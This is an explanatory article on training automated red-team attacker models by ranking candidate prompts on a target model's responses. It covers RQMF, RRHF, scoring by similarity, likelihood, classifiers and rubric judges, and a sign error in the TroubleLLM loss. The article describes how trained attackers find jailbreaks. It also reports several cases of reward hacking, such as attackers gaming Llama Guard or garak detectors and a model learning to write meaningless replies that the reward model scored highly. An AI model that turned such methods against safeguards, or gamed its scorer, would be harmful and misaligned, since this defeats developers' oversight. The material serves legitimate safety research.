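# Training automated red-team models by ranking prompts on the target model's responses

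## What automated red teaming is and what it means to train without labels

Red teaming is the practice of attacking one's own system to find its failures before an outsider does. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to US military wargames, in which some of a force's own members played the enemy. To red-team a language model, a tester usually writes a prompt, reads the response and records whether it was unsafe, for example because it was abusive or useful to someone planning a crime. Automated red teaming gives the tester's job to a second language model, the attacker, which writes prompts for the model under test, the target. In one family of methods, developers score several candidate prompts by how the target responds, rank them and train the attacker on the ranking, without anyone labeling individual prompts by hand.

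### Why developers test this way, and what people cost

Language models fail in ways their developers did not think of. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) opens with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took down after hostile users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. Safeguards have improved since, but attackers can still get around them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found universal jailbreaks, techniques that override safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested.

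Human testers can find such failures, but they have to be paid. In the best-documented early effort, Anthropic recruited 324 US crowdworkers, who produced 38,961 attacks (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). Most of the workers came through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and were paid $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations. At that rate, the whole dataset would have cost roughly $58,000 to $74,000 in wages, which is not much for an AI company. Quality was the bigger problem. About 50 workers wrote some 80% of the attacks, and some of them repeatedly filled in one template to finish more tasks.

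Expert time costs more, and newer models need more of it. AISI's testers took about 40 times as long to find a biological-misuse jailbreak in one model as in another released six months earlier. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Human attacks also become less useful as training data. In *GPT-Red*, OpenAI's account of its trained attacker, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue that existing attack datasets are too small, so a model trained on them quickly overfits to their patterns and remains vulnerable to an adversary who adapts.

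The work may also harm red-teamers psychologically. Unlike content moderators, they have to play the part of malicious people, and Pendse and colleagues collect reports of guilt, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts among them. But there is little empirical research on the question, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes, and Anthropic's crowdworkers mostly said they enjoyed the task. The harm probably depends a lot on the subject matter and on how long a person does the work.

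A model can write hundreds of thousands of prompts, but a person or another system still has to decide which responses were unsafe. Perez and colleagues generated half a million test questions in their first experiment. A person who spent ten seconds labelling each reply would need about 1,400 hours, and a training run that keeps producing new prompts would add more replies to label in every round.

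### The training loop

Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) built a simple version of the loop at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia to test the filters around financial-services models. The version they describe in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* has five steps.

1. The attacker receives a context, meaning an instruction such as a topic, a keyword or a goal, and writes several candidate prompts for it. The bank's system takes four goals per round and writes 12 candidates for each, so 48 in all.
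2. The target responds to every candidate.
3. A scorer turns each response into a number, the ranking score. At the bank this is usually a language model that rates from 0 to 1 how far the response complied with policy, and the attacker's reward is one minus that rating.
4. The scores put the candidates for one context in order. Liu and colleagues measure each reward against the average for its goal, which preserves the order and also records how far apart the candidates were.
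5. An update changes the attacker's weights, so that candidates which beat their rivals become more probable and the others less so. The new attacker then starts the next round.

Each of the bank's runs lasted 50 rounds and produced 2,400 candidates before filtering. The training was online because the attacker kept learning from prompts it had just written. Offline training uses a fixed set of prompts and never adds the attacker's own.

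The update in the last step is a form of fine-tuning: a developer takes a model that has already learned general language from a very large body of text and trains it further on a smaller, specialised set. Most updates of this kind act on the log-likelihood that the model assigns to a text. A language model reads the text so far and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur gives the probability of the whole text, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For a prompt $q$ with tokens $q_1, \dots, q_n$, written for a context $c$,

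$$\log p(q \mid c) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(q_t \mid c, q_{<t}).$$

Suppose a prompt has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. Their product is 0.0625, and its natural logarithm, the prompt's log-likelihood, is about −2.77. A prompt twice as long, with the same three probabilities repeated, has a log-likelihood of about −5.55, although its tokens are no less probable on average. Many methods therefore divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens, which gives about −0.92 for both prompts. Training an attacker towards a candidate prompt means raising this number for that candidate.

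The usual measure of the result is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of prompts whose responses a judge counts as unsafe. The judge is a classifier or a language model. If $J(q_i, y_i)$ is 1 when the judge counts the response $y_i$ to prompt $q_i$ as unsafe and 0 otherwise, then over $N$ prompts

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} J(q_i, y_i).$$

Wallace and colleagues instead report the percentage of test scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds, however many attempts the attacker made. This figure can be much higher than the per-prompt ASR. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the per-prompt ASR would be 10%, but the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 65%.

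### From filtering to ranking, 2022 to 2024

Perez and colleagues built most of this loop in February 2022, but without the ranking. Their target was a chatbot built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher model, and their attacker was another copy of Gopher. A smaller classifier estimated the probability that a reply was offensive. They first sampled half a million questions and kept the 18,444 (3.7%) that drew an offensive reply. They then fine-tuned the attacker to raise the log-likelihood of those questions, and the share of its questions that drew offensive replies rose to 8.7%.

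The last method was reinforcement learning, in which a model writes text, receives a numerical reward for it and shifts towards text that earns a higher reward. The classifier's output served as the reward, and the same classifier was used to measure the rate. The rate ranged from 13.9% to 42.3%, depending on how strongly a penalty kept the attacker close to its starting point, compared with 11.7% for questions written by paid human adversaries. The 42.3% figure somewhat overstates the method's success, since 78% of the questions in that run contained the same word.

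Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, objected to starting with a ready-made classifier. They argued that if a developer can already recognise bad output automatically, the developer can filter it out, and red teaming adds little. They instead sampled statements from a GPT-3 model, had people label 20,000 of them as true by common knowledge, false or neither, trained classifiers on the labels, and then trained an attacker against those classifiers. For comparison, they trained another attacker against classifiers built from an existing dataset of true and false claims. That second attacker drifted into toxic nonsense, which those classifiers reliably marked as false. The first attacker worked better, but it needed human labelling.

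In *TroubleLLM*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) at Ant Group and the Chinese University of Hong Kong wrote that no reliable model existed for evaluating responses across all domains, and that human evaluation was costly and harmed the evaluators. They instead compared the target's response to each prompt with a reference answer from ChatGPT, ranked the prompts for each context by how far the two diverged, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the ranking. They named the method Rank Query from Model Feedback (RQMF) and described it as unsupervised.

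Perez and colleagues had trained a language model to test the safety of language models two years before TroubleLLM, and had steered it with written instructions. The TroubleLLM paper does not cite them, and its claim that TroubleLLM is the first such model is hard to accept. Its narrower contributions were to train on keyword, topic and style conditions and to use a ranking where earlier work had used a classifier's verdict.

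### Three things "without labels" can mean

Papers on automated red teaming use "unsupervised" and "automatic" to mean several different things. In every method a machine still scores each prompt, so the terms describe where human judgement is used.

In the weakest sense, training without labels means that no person labels each prompt during training. Perez and colleagues already met this standard, since a classifier scored every reply. In a stronger sense, it means that the training loop contains no safety classifier trained on human labels. Perez and colleagues did not meet this standard, because their classifier learned from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, in which people had talked with chatbots and marked the offensive turns. In the strongest sense, it would mean that no safety knowledge derived from humans enters anywhere, whether through the scorer, the starting prompts, the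 list of topics or a model that people had earlier trained to behave safely.

RQMF meets the stronger claim because its score comes from a general text-similarity model, which uses no labels about harm. It falls far short of the strongest claim. ChatGPT's reference answers are useful because OpenAI had used human feedback to make ChatGPT decline or deflect risky requests, so they still depend on human judgements. The training prompts come from SafetyPrompts, a collection that Xu and colleagues themselves class as human-based and that is already sorted by safety topic and type of attack. Calling the whole system "unsupervised" is therefore misleading, although the term fits the ranking step.

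Other methods also rely on more human input than their descriptions suggest. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) say in *AUTO-RT* that their method removes the reliance on human intervention, but Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, scores every response, and the harmful behaviours they test come from a public benchmark. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier trained attackers and found that all the ones they discuss relied on content-safety classifiers. Their own system at NVIDIA avoids these classifiers during training. Instead, one language model writes a marking rubric for each goal and another applies it. People still chose the goals, though, and the models that write and apply the rubrics have had safety training themselves.

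| Method | Source of the training score | No human label per prompt | No classifier trained on human labels | No human-derived safety knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | Offensiveness classifier | Yes | No | No |
| Casper and colleagues | Classifiers trained on 20,000 labelled statements | Yes | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues (AUTO-RT) | Llama Guard 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Xu and colleagues (TroubleLLM) | Similarity to ChatGPT's response | Yes | Yes | No |
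| Padmakumar and colleagues | Language-model judge with generated rubrics | Yes | Yes | No |

Probably no useful method could fill the last column. Mechanical checks come closest. For example, the Commonwealth Bank team scores one kind of failure by whether a service responds inconsistently to paraphrases of the same request, which requires no learned notion of harm. But someone still had to decide that inconsistency was worth finding, and most of what developers mean by "unsafe" has no such simple test.

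### Why an order may be easier to get than a score

People disagree about whether an attack succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers re-rate 1,000 of their attacks on a five-point scale and measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. With the original attacker's rating included, kappa was 0.32. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker's own rating raised it to 0.55, which is still only fair. To collect training data, they gave workers an easier task, which was to pick the more harmful of two responses at each turn, without a definition of "harmful". This choice suggests that the researchers trusted comparisons more than a definition. However, the workers compared responses to the same prompt, whereas RQMF ranks prompts, and the kappa figures do not show that people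 agree more when comparing pairs.

An automatic scorer can be miscalibrated and still rank candidates correctly. Let $r_i$ be the score of candidate $i$, and suppose the scorer distorts it into $g(r_i)$, where $g$ is any strictly increasing function. Then $g(r_i) < g(r_j)$ exactly when $r_i < r_j$, so the order doesn't change. For example, a scorer that gives inflated scores to everything about medicine will make an absolute count of medical failures wrong but leave the ranking of 12 medical prompts unchanged. Ranking also needs no cut-off, and published cut-offs look rather arbitrary. Perez and colleagues counted a reply as offensive at a classifier probability of 0.5, while Casper and colleagues set the cut-off for toxicity at 0.1.

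Graded scores also have a practical advantage over yes-or-no rewards. AUTO-RT found that as a target becomes safer, almost every response is marked safe, and a yes-or-no reward then gives the attacker nothing to learn from. A graded score can still separate a flat refusal from a response that half engages with the request, so even a group of 12 failures can be ranked. If the scores in a group hardly differ, the order is mostly noise, so the bank's system drops such groups.

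Ranking does not correct a scorer whose errors vary between candidates within a context. If the scorer overrates nonsense, as the ready-made truth classifiers did for Casper and colleagues, nonsense ranks highest and the attacker learns to write it. When the bank's team checked early results by hand, they found a milder form of this problem, in which the rewards could overstate the number of real bypasses. Ranking also shows only how candidates compare with each other. The target may have politely refused even the top candidate of 12, so a developer who trains on rank alone needs a separate judge to check whether the target did anything unsafe.

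## Scoring a prompt from the target model's response

Published methods score prompts in four main ways. They compare the target's response with a reference answer, measure the probabilities the target assigns to prewritten answers, run a safety classifier on the response, or use a general-purpose language model as a judge. Each method sometimes ranks the wrong prompt first.

### Similarity to a reference answer

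During TroubleLLM's training, the target was BELLE, an open-source chat model. SafetyPrompts already paired each prompt with ChatGPT's response, which served as the reference answer. Xu and colleagues compared the two models' responses using Sentence-BERT, a model that turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers), so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Let $u_k$ be the vector for BELLE's response to candidate $k$ and $v_k$ the vector for ChatGPT's. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

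$$r_k = \frac{u_k \cdot v_k}{\lVert u_k \rVert \, \lVert v_k \rVert}.$$

A value near 1 means the two responses have nearly the same content, and a value near 0 means they have little in common. The method assumes that ChatGPT responds safely, so it treats low similarity as a sign that the prompt misled BELLE. The candidate with the lowest $r_k$ for a context is therefore the most misleading.

How well this works depends on both models' behavior. Suppose four candidates for one context get the responses below (the similarity values are invented).

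| Candidate | Target's response | Reference answer | Similarity | Rank | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refusal | Refusal | 0.90 | 4 | Correct |
| B | Unsafe | Safe | 0.30 | 1 | Correct |
| C | Unsafe | Unsafe in much the same way | 0.85 | 3 | Missed |
| D | Harmless | Harmless but different | 0.35 | 2 | False alarm |

The score handles A and B as intended. Candidate C drew unsafe responses from both models, which arguably makes it the most valuable of the four prompts, yet it ranks just above a prompt that both models refused. Candidate D is a harmless question with many good answers. Two models asked to suggest a name for a cat will probably suggest different names, and Sentence-BERT can't distinguish this kind of disagreement from a safety failure. Training on this ranking would push the attacker towards D and away from C.

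Misses like C matter a lot for TroubleLLM because Xu and colleagues later tested their prompts on ChatGPT. Their score ranks prompts poorly if they make ChatGPT misbehave in the same way as BELLE.

A prompt also ranks as a success against BELLE if BELLE refuses and ChatGPT, the reference model, gives an unsafe response, because the similarity is low. This was probably uncommon with BELLE as the target, but it could happen often if a developer reused old ChatGPT answers to test a newer and safer model.

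Xu and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They report that the similarity model has "high accuracy and low recall for risky responses", which they attribute to its training on a general task. Recall is the share of unsafe responses that a scorer catches. By "accuracy" they presumably mean precision, the share of flagged responses that are unsafe. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are unsafe, and a scorer flags 12, of which 10 are unsafe. Its precision is 83% and its recall is 20%. Its accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all responses it classifies correctly, is 95.8%, but a scorer that never flagged anything would reach 95%. Xu and colleagues give no figures for precision or recall, so it's hard to know how good the score was.

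One likely cause of the low recall is that similarity depends heavily on subject matter. A refusal that restates the request and explains why it is dangerous shares a lot of vocabulary with a response that complies, so their Sentence-BERT similarity may be fairly high even though only the refusal is safe.

Their remedy, Top 1/K sampling, takes K candidates for the same context, with K at least 3, and selects the one with the lowest similarity as the most likely to mislead an ordinary model. Using only the lowest score makes sense if the scorer is usually right when similarity is very low. However, the lowest of three similarities need not be low. If each prompt had an independent 10% chance of drawing an unsafe response, all three candidates would be harmless in 73% of contexts, and the one selected would be a false positive. With ten candidates, this would happen in 35% of contexts. In the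 actual training run, each context had between one and three scored responses, and a context with only one leaves nothing to rank.

A larger K would not fix the bias towards open-ended questions, and TroubleLLM's score has no baseline to correct for it. A developer could add one by sampling several ChatGPT responses to the same prompt, measuring how much they differ from each other, and counting only the divergence between ChatGPT and the target beyond that amount.

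### The target's own likelihoods

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) do subtract a baseline in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, but from a different kind of score. They train an attacker and a target in alternation. Each prompt in their dataset comes with a preferred and a dispreferred answer. The attacker rewrites the prompt into eight candidates, and the score measures how far each candidate shifts the target towards the dispreferred answer. During scoring, the target only assigns a likelihood to each of the two answers and doesn't write a response.

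For a candidate $x'$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a dispreferred answer $y^-$, the reward is

$$R(x') = \log \frac{p_{\text{target}}(y^- \mid x')}{p_{\text{target}}(y^+ \mid x')} - \alpha \log \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x')}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x')}.$$

The first term is positive when the target gives the dispreferred answer a higher probability than the preferred one. The second term is the same log-ratio for a reference model, a copy of the target from before the training began. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much of this baseline to subtract.

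The weight $\alpha$ can change which candidate scores higher. Suppose that after the first candidate, the target model gives the dispreferred answer a log-likelihood of −40 and the preferred answer −42, for a log-ratio of 2, while the reference model's log-ratio is 1. After the second candidate, the target's log-ratio is 2.5 and the reference model's is 5. With $\alpha = 0$, the second candidate scores higher, 2.5 to 2. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the first scores higher, 1.8 to 1.5, because the reference model was already very vulnerable to the second.

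Setting $\alpha$ to 1 would count only the weaknesses that have changed since training started. But the target and the reference model begin as the same model, so in the first round the two log-ratios would be equal and every candidate would score exactly zero, leaving no way to rank them. This may partly explain why $\alpha = 1$ gave the worst results of the values Wang and colleagues tried. Their best value was 0.2, though the results showed no clear trend between 0 and 0.6 and came from only 60 test prompts.

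Unlike text similarity, this score has a direction, so a harmless difference between two answers doesn't count as a failure. Like other graded scores, it can also rank candidates that the target would all refuse. The two answers may differ in length, but the same two are used for all eight candidates, so this mostly shifts the eight scores together. Scoring one original prompt takes 32 likelihood calculations (eight candidates, two answers and two models). Each is faster than generating a response of the same length, because a model can process all the tokens of an existing text at once. The main restriction is that an outsider who can only chat with a model usually can't compute the likelihood of an arbitrary answer under it, although the model's developer can.

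The method needs a human label for each original prompt, but not for each rewritten one. The original prompts and their answer pairs come from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). This part has 42,537 training prompts with two responses each, and it records which response people preferred. That preference decides which answer goes on top of the fraction. Wang and colleagues say that their reward removes the reliance on external assessment, but this is true only of the rewritten prompts, which no person or classifier scores.

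The score can also go wrong in ways that have nothing to do with labels:

- A high ratio doesn't mean that the target would produce the dispreferred answer. In the example above, both answers have log-likelihoods around −40, so the target would almost never write either of them word for word. It might well refuse in its own words.
- The ratio also rises when the preferred answer becomes less likely. A rewrite that changes the subject can make a sensible answer to the original prompt look out of place, without making the target any more willing to cause harm.
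- "Dispreferred" only means worse than the alternative. If both answers were harmless, the score rewards a tilt towards the slightly less good one.

Wang and colleagues also claim that their reward prevents reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. They compared their reward with scores from a separate reward model trained on the same dataset. In the examples they print, the attacker trained against the reward model kept returning to one kind of fictional framing, while the attacker trained on likelihoods varied its approach more. But they print only three examples, and neither these nor their main comparison, which measures how robust the target became, directly tests whether the attacker was gaming the score.

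### A safety classifier's probability

A safety classifier avoids the problem of ready-made answers because it reads what the target actually wrote. One widely used example is Meta's Llama Guard. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to read a list of unsafe categories and a conversation, and then to output "safe" or "unsafe". Each of these words is a single token, so the probability of the first token gives a score without any further machinery. For a prompt $q$, a response $y$ and guidelines $g$,

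$$s(q, y) = p(\text{unsafe} \mid g, q, y).$$

A developer can choose which categories to include in the guidelines. If the context specifies prompts about fraud, the guidelines can list only fraud, and a response that is merely rude shouldn't win. Inan and colleagues trained their model for this use. They sometimes deleted the violated categories from the guidelines and changed the example's label to "safe", so that the model would learn to judge only by the listed categories.

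Inan and colleagues took opening prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data, generated a mix of compliant and refusing responses with an internal Llama model, and had Meta's in-house red team label the results. The final dataset has 13,997 prompt-response pairs, each with a category and a safe-or-unsafe label for both the prompt and the response. The red team assigned 4,292 responses to criminal planning but only 96 to suicide and self-harm. A quarter of the dataset went to evaluation, so roughly 70 self-harm responses remained for training. A ranking of self-harm prompts therefore rests on far fewer labeled examples than a ranking of prompts about crime.

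Some failures fall outside the categories. According to *AgentRedBench* (2026), Llama Guard and three other well-known guard systems were trained on chat-style data rather than tool output, such as the contents of an email or file that an AI agent opens. Padmakumar and colleagues similarly point out that most content-safety datasets contain few if any examples of malware or data theft. An attacker trained on such a classifier's scores gets little reward for finding these failures, so it will probably learn to look for other kinds.

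The probability is the classifier's confidence that a response breaks the rules, whereas a developer wants to rank responses by how bad they are. A plain insult may score 0.99, while partial but dangerous technical help scores 0.6 because the case is less clear. Ranking by probability therefore favours obvious violations over serious ones.

Llama Guard reads the attacker's prompt as well as the target's response, so the attacker could raise the score of a mild response by putting alarming wording in the prompt. Inan and colleagues warn that prompt injection, meaning text written to override a model's instructions, could affect the classifier. In ordinary moderation this is a risk from malicious users, but it is more to be expected in attacker training, which searches for whatever text raises the score.

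### A language model with a rubric

A general-purpose language model can judge kinds of failure for which no classifier exists, if someone can describe them. In the NVIDIA system, Padmakumar and colleagues asked a large model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, to write five yes-or-no questions about the target's response for each adversarial goal. A "yes" to a question means that the attack achieved its goal. During training, a judge model applied the questions to each response. A successful attack scored 1.0, a well-formed attack that failed scored 0, and output from which the system couldn't extract an attack scored −0.2.

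The resulting ranking is coarse, because all the successful attacks in a group tie with each other, and so do all the well-formed failures. Five questions could in principle give a score from 0 to 5, which would separate a response that met one criterion from one that met none, but the attacker was given only the final verdict.

Before training, the NVIDIA team had compared how well three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and the Qwen model) wrote and applied rubrics. The team checked the models' judgments against detectors from garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for vulnerabilities, mostly with programmed rules such as text patterns. The three models agreed with the detectors about equally often, and the team chose Qwen because its licence suited commercial use. The judge needed no labelled responses.

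The team had also tried using garak's detectors directly as the reward, and the results show why a flexible judge can be worth the extra computation. The malware detector checked only whether the response contained code, because deciding whether a program is malicious is extremely hard. The attacker learned to make vague requests for a script, which earned the full reward whether or not the resulting code could do any damage. With rubrics and a wider range of goals, Padmakumar and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. They suggest that the variety of goals and detailed instructions helped. These changed together with the judge, so the rubric may explain only part of the improvement.

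#### Using the target as its own judge

The team also compared using Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, as the judge for every target with having each target apply the rubric to its own responses. They report that the target was "generally more effective" as a judge than Qwen3-8B, meaning that it led to better attackers.

This result is surprising, because a target that can't recognise a response as harmful should be more likely both to give that response and to approve it. The rubric probably reduces this problem, since deciding whether a response contains a working example of some behaviour takes less moral judgement than deciding whether it is unsafe.

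The evidence is also weaker than it first appears. Padmakumar and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12b-it and Mixtral-8x22B as targets. When Qwen3-8B is the target, the two options for the judge are the same model, so only the other two targets can show a difference. Both are larger than Qwen3-8B, Mixtral by a factor of almost 20, and they may have judged better because of their size rather than because they were the targets. Having Gemma judge Mixtral's responses, and Mixtral judge Gemma's, would help to separate the two explanations. The paper gives no figures for the comparison between judges, and all its results come from single training runs. The attacker that did best on unfamiliar goals was trained against Qwen3-8B, for which the two judges are the same.

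Using the target model as the judge still has a practical advantage, since the developer runs one fewer model. But the finding suggests only that self-judging doesn't ruin training, and doesn't prove that it improves training.

### A language model that compares two responses

A judge can compare two responses and pick the more harmful one, instead of scoring each separately. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) builds a search method around these comparisons. It does not train an attacker, but its judge solves the same scoring problem, and each of the judge's decisions is in effect a preference pair.

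The method keeps an archive of prompts in a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far. In every round, a language model rewrites a prompt from the archive to fit a chosen cell. The target responds to the new prompt, and a judge compares this response with the response to the cell's current prompt. If the new response is more harmful, the new prompt replaces the current one.

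The judge is an instruction-tuned Llama 2 70B model, and it sees only the two responses. A shocking prompt therefore can't win on its wording, which avoids one weakness of Llama Guard's score. But the judge also loses context that it sometimes needs, because a short "yes" can be harmless or appalling depending on the question.

Language models often favour an answer because it comes first or second, so the judge compares the pair twice in each order and the majority verdict is used. Each round therefore takes four calls to the judge, along with two to the rewriting model and one to the target. In a run of 2,000 rounds, the judge accounts for 8,000 of the 14,000 batched calls.

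Samvelyan and colleagues give two reasons for preferring comparisons. The first is that language models agree with people more often when they compare two answers than when they grade a single one. They take this from earlier research on language models as judges of chatbots and did not test it for harmfulness. Their human check used safe-or-unsafe verdicts on single responses.

The second reason is that a fixed scale has a maximum. Once a prompt scores 1.0, no later prompt can beat it, and the search stops improving. To test this, they built a version that replaced a prompt whenever Llama Guard gave the new response a higher probability of being unsafe. This version did better than the pairwise judge when Llama Guard measured success, and worse when GPT-4 did. They interpret this as reward hacking, which seems right, because the search found responses that Llama Guard rated as more unsafe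 than an independent judge did. They also considered its prompts lower in quality. After the Llama Guard score reached its maximum, the archive rarely changed, whereas the pairwise version kept replacing prompts.

It's less clear that the comparison format caused the better results, because the two versions also used different models. The one that compared responses used a general 70-billion-parameter model, while the one that scored them used a specialised classifier a tenth of that size. A cleaner test would ask the same 70B judge for a numerical rating in one run and a comparison in the other. The steady replacement of prompts could mean that they kept getting better, but a judge that chose at random would also keep replacing them.

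Scores near the ceiling can still be ranked, since 0.9999 is higher than 0.999, but differences this small are probably noise. A pairwise judge may detect a real difference between two responses that are both clearly unsafe.

Pairwise comparison requires many judge calls when a method ranks many candidates per context. Twelve candidates form 66 pairs, so judging each pair four times would take 264 calls, compared with 12 for scoring each response once. The results also may not form a consistent order, because a judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Rainbow Teaming avoids both problems by comparing each new candidate only with the one currently in its cell. A developer who needs only one preference pair per context can similarly compare just two candidates.

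Samvelyan and colleagues also combined a judge with a reference answer, in an experiment on trivia questions that a model gets wrong. The target was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and the 70-billion-parameter version supplied the reference answer. A question counted as a success only if the judge decided that it was factual and objective and that the larger model's answer was better, so a difference in wording between two acceptable answers was not enough. A safety version could ask whether the target's response was more harmful than the reference answer. This would handle candidate D in the table above, but it could still miss candidate C, where both models gave an unsafe response.

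## The ranking loss of Rank Query from Model Feedback

After scoring the candidates for a context, a developer has to use their ranking to update the attacker's weights. In *RRHF*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained chat models on ranked responses, and Xu and colleagues applied the RRHF loss to attack prompts with few changes. But the formulas Xu and colleagues printed conflict with their description of the method and, taken literally, would train the attacker on the wrong prompts.

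### Ranking responses: RRHF

Yuan and colleagues designed RRHF (Rank Responses to align Human Feedback) as a simpler alternative to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the most common reinforcement-learning algorithm for training chat models on human preferences. Standard PPO keeps four models in memory: the model in training, a frozen copy of it, a reward model that scores responses, and a value model that estimates a baseline for those scores. RRHF needs only one or two, and it adds about 30 lines to ordinary fine-tuning code.

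For each query $x$, the developer collects several responses from any source, including the model itself, other models and people. A reward model or a person gives each response $y_i$ a score $r_i$, where higher is better. The model in training supplies a second number for each response, its mean log-likelihood per token:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_t \log P(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}).$$

The ranking loss checks whether the two numbers put each pair of responses in the same order:

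$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j).$$

In every pair, $j$ is the response with the higher reward. If the model gives $i$ a higher mean log-likelihood than $j$, the pair adds the difference, $p_i - p_j$, to the loss. Otherwise, it adds nothing. Yuan and colleagues also add an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the response with the highest reward, and weight the two terms equally.

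The RRHF experiments used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and started from Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. RRHF reached an average reward of −1.03, the same as PPO, and −0.96 with a different way of sampling the responses. When people compared 100 pairs of responses from RRHF and PPO, RRHF won 27, lost 25 and tied 48. Removing the ranking loss lowered the average reward from −1.03 to −1.14. Three runs of a closely related setup ranged only from −1.05 to −1.01, so the ranking loss probably helped, though modestly.

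The trained model's average reward was usually close to the average reward of the best response for each query in its training data. With four responses sampled from Alpaca and two from the dataset, the best responses averaged −0.95 and the trained model scored −1.02. With only the two from the dataset, the figures were −1.28 and −1.31. If the same is true of attack prompts, an attacker trained this way will become about as misleading as the best candidate in each context, and won't improve much beyond that without new candidates.

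These runs were offline, since Yuan and colleagues sampled all the responses before training. They also tried an online version, which updated the sampling model every 32 steps. Its average reward rose to 0.34, but the model had learned to write friendly, meaningless replies that the reward model scored highly. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point lowered the reward to −0.86 and restored sensible text.

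### Ranking prompts: RQMF

RQMF uses the same loss, with the context $c$ in place of the query and the candidate prompt $q$ in place of the response:

$$L_{\text{RQMF}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; l_i - l_j), \qquad l_k = \frac{1}{|q_k|} \sum_t \log p(q_{k,t} \mid c, q_{k,<t}).$$

Here $l_k$ is the mean log-likelihood that the attacker assigns to candidate $k$. In RRHF, the reward measures the quality of the text that the model learns to write. In RQMF, the attacker learns to write prompts, and the ranking score comes from another model's response to them. The loss has the same form in both cases because it uses the scores only to decide which candidate in each pair should be more likely.

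The second term is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a single candidate, the one with the highest score:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log p(q_{k^*,t} \mid c, q_{k^*,<t}), \qquad k^* = \arg\max_k r_k.$$

The ranking loss compares prompts by the mean log-likelihood of their tokens, not the sum, so a correct order doesn't guarantee that the attacker will write the better prompt more often. Suppose one candidate has 10 tokens with a mean log-likelihood of −2.2 and a better one has 30 tokens with a mean of −2.0. The better prompt has the higher mean, so the ranking loss doesn't penalize the pair. But the chance of writing a whole prompt depends on the sum, which is −22 for the first and −60 for the second, so the attacker is vastly more likely to write the first. This probably matters little if the aim is for the attacker to learn the style of the better prompts rather than reproduce them exactly.

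### The sign conflict

In the TroubleLLM paper, $r_k$ is the similarity to ChatGPT's response, so the candidate with the lowest $r$ is the most misleading. But the ranking loss makes candidates with higher $r$ more likely, and the fine-tuning term picks the candidate with the highest $r$. Xu and colleagues introduce the fine-tuning term as a way to learn the prompt that misleads models most, but by their own definition it selects the one that misled the target least.

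Suppose a context has three candidates. Candidate X has a similarity of 0.9 and a mean log-likelihood of −2.0, Y has 0.6 and −2.4, and Z has 0.3 and −2.2. By the description in the text, Z is the most misleading and X the least. For the training to work as intended, $r$ must be the negative of similarity, so that Z has the highest score.

| Pair | Should be more likely if $r$ is negative similarity | Loss | Should be more likely as printed | Loss |
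|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | Y | 0.4 | X | 0 |
| X and Z | Z | 0.2 | X | 0 |
| Y and Z | Z | 0 | Y | 0.2 |
| Total | | 0.6 | | 0.2 |

With negative similarity, the attacker has two pairs in the wrong order, both involving X. The ranking term makes X less likely and Y and Z more likely, and the fine-tuning term makes Z more likely still. With the formulas as printed, only Y and Z are in the wrong order. The ranking term then makes Z, the most misleading prompt, less likely and Y more likely. The fine-tuning term makes X more likely, although the target and ChatGPT gave nearly the same response to it.

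The most likely explanation is a notation error. The formulas match RRHF's term for term, and in RRHF a high $r$ means a good response. Xu and colleagues seem to have replaced the reward with similarity without reversing the sign. Adding a minus sign to the definition of $r$ would fix both formulas, as would using $r = 1 - \text{similarity}$ or any other score that falls as similarity rises, because the formulas depend only on the order of the scores.

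Xu and colleagues' paper alone doesn't show which version they ran, and it links to no code. Yuan and colleagues released code for RRHF, but it couldn't settle the question even if Xu and colleagues reused it. The RRHF loss takes the scores as an input, so the sign would depend on how Xu and colleagues prepared their data.

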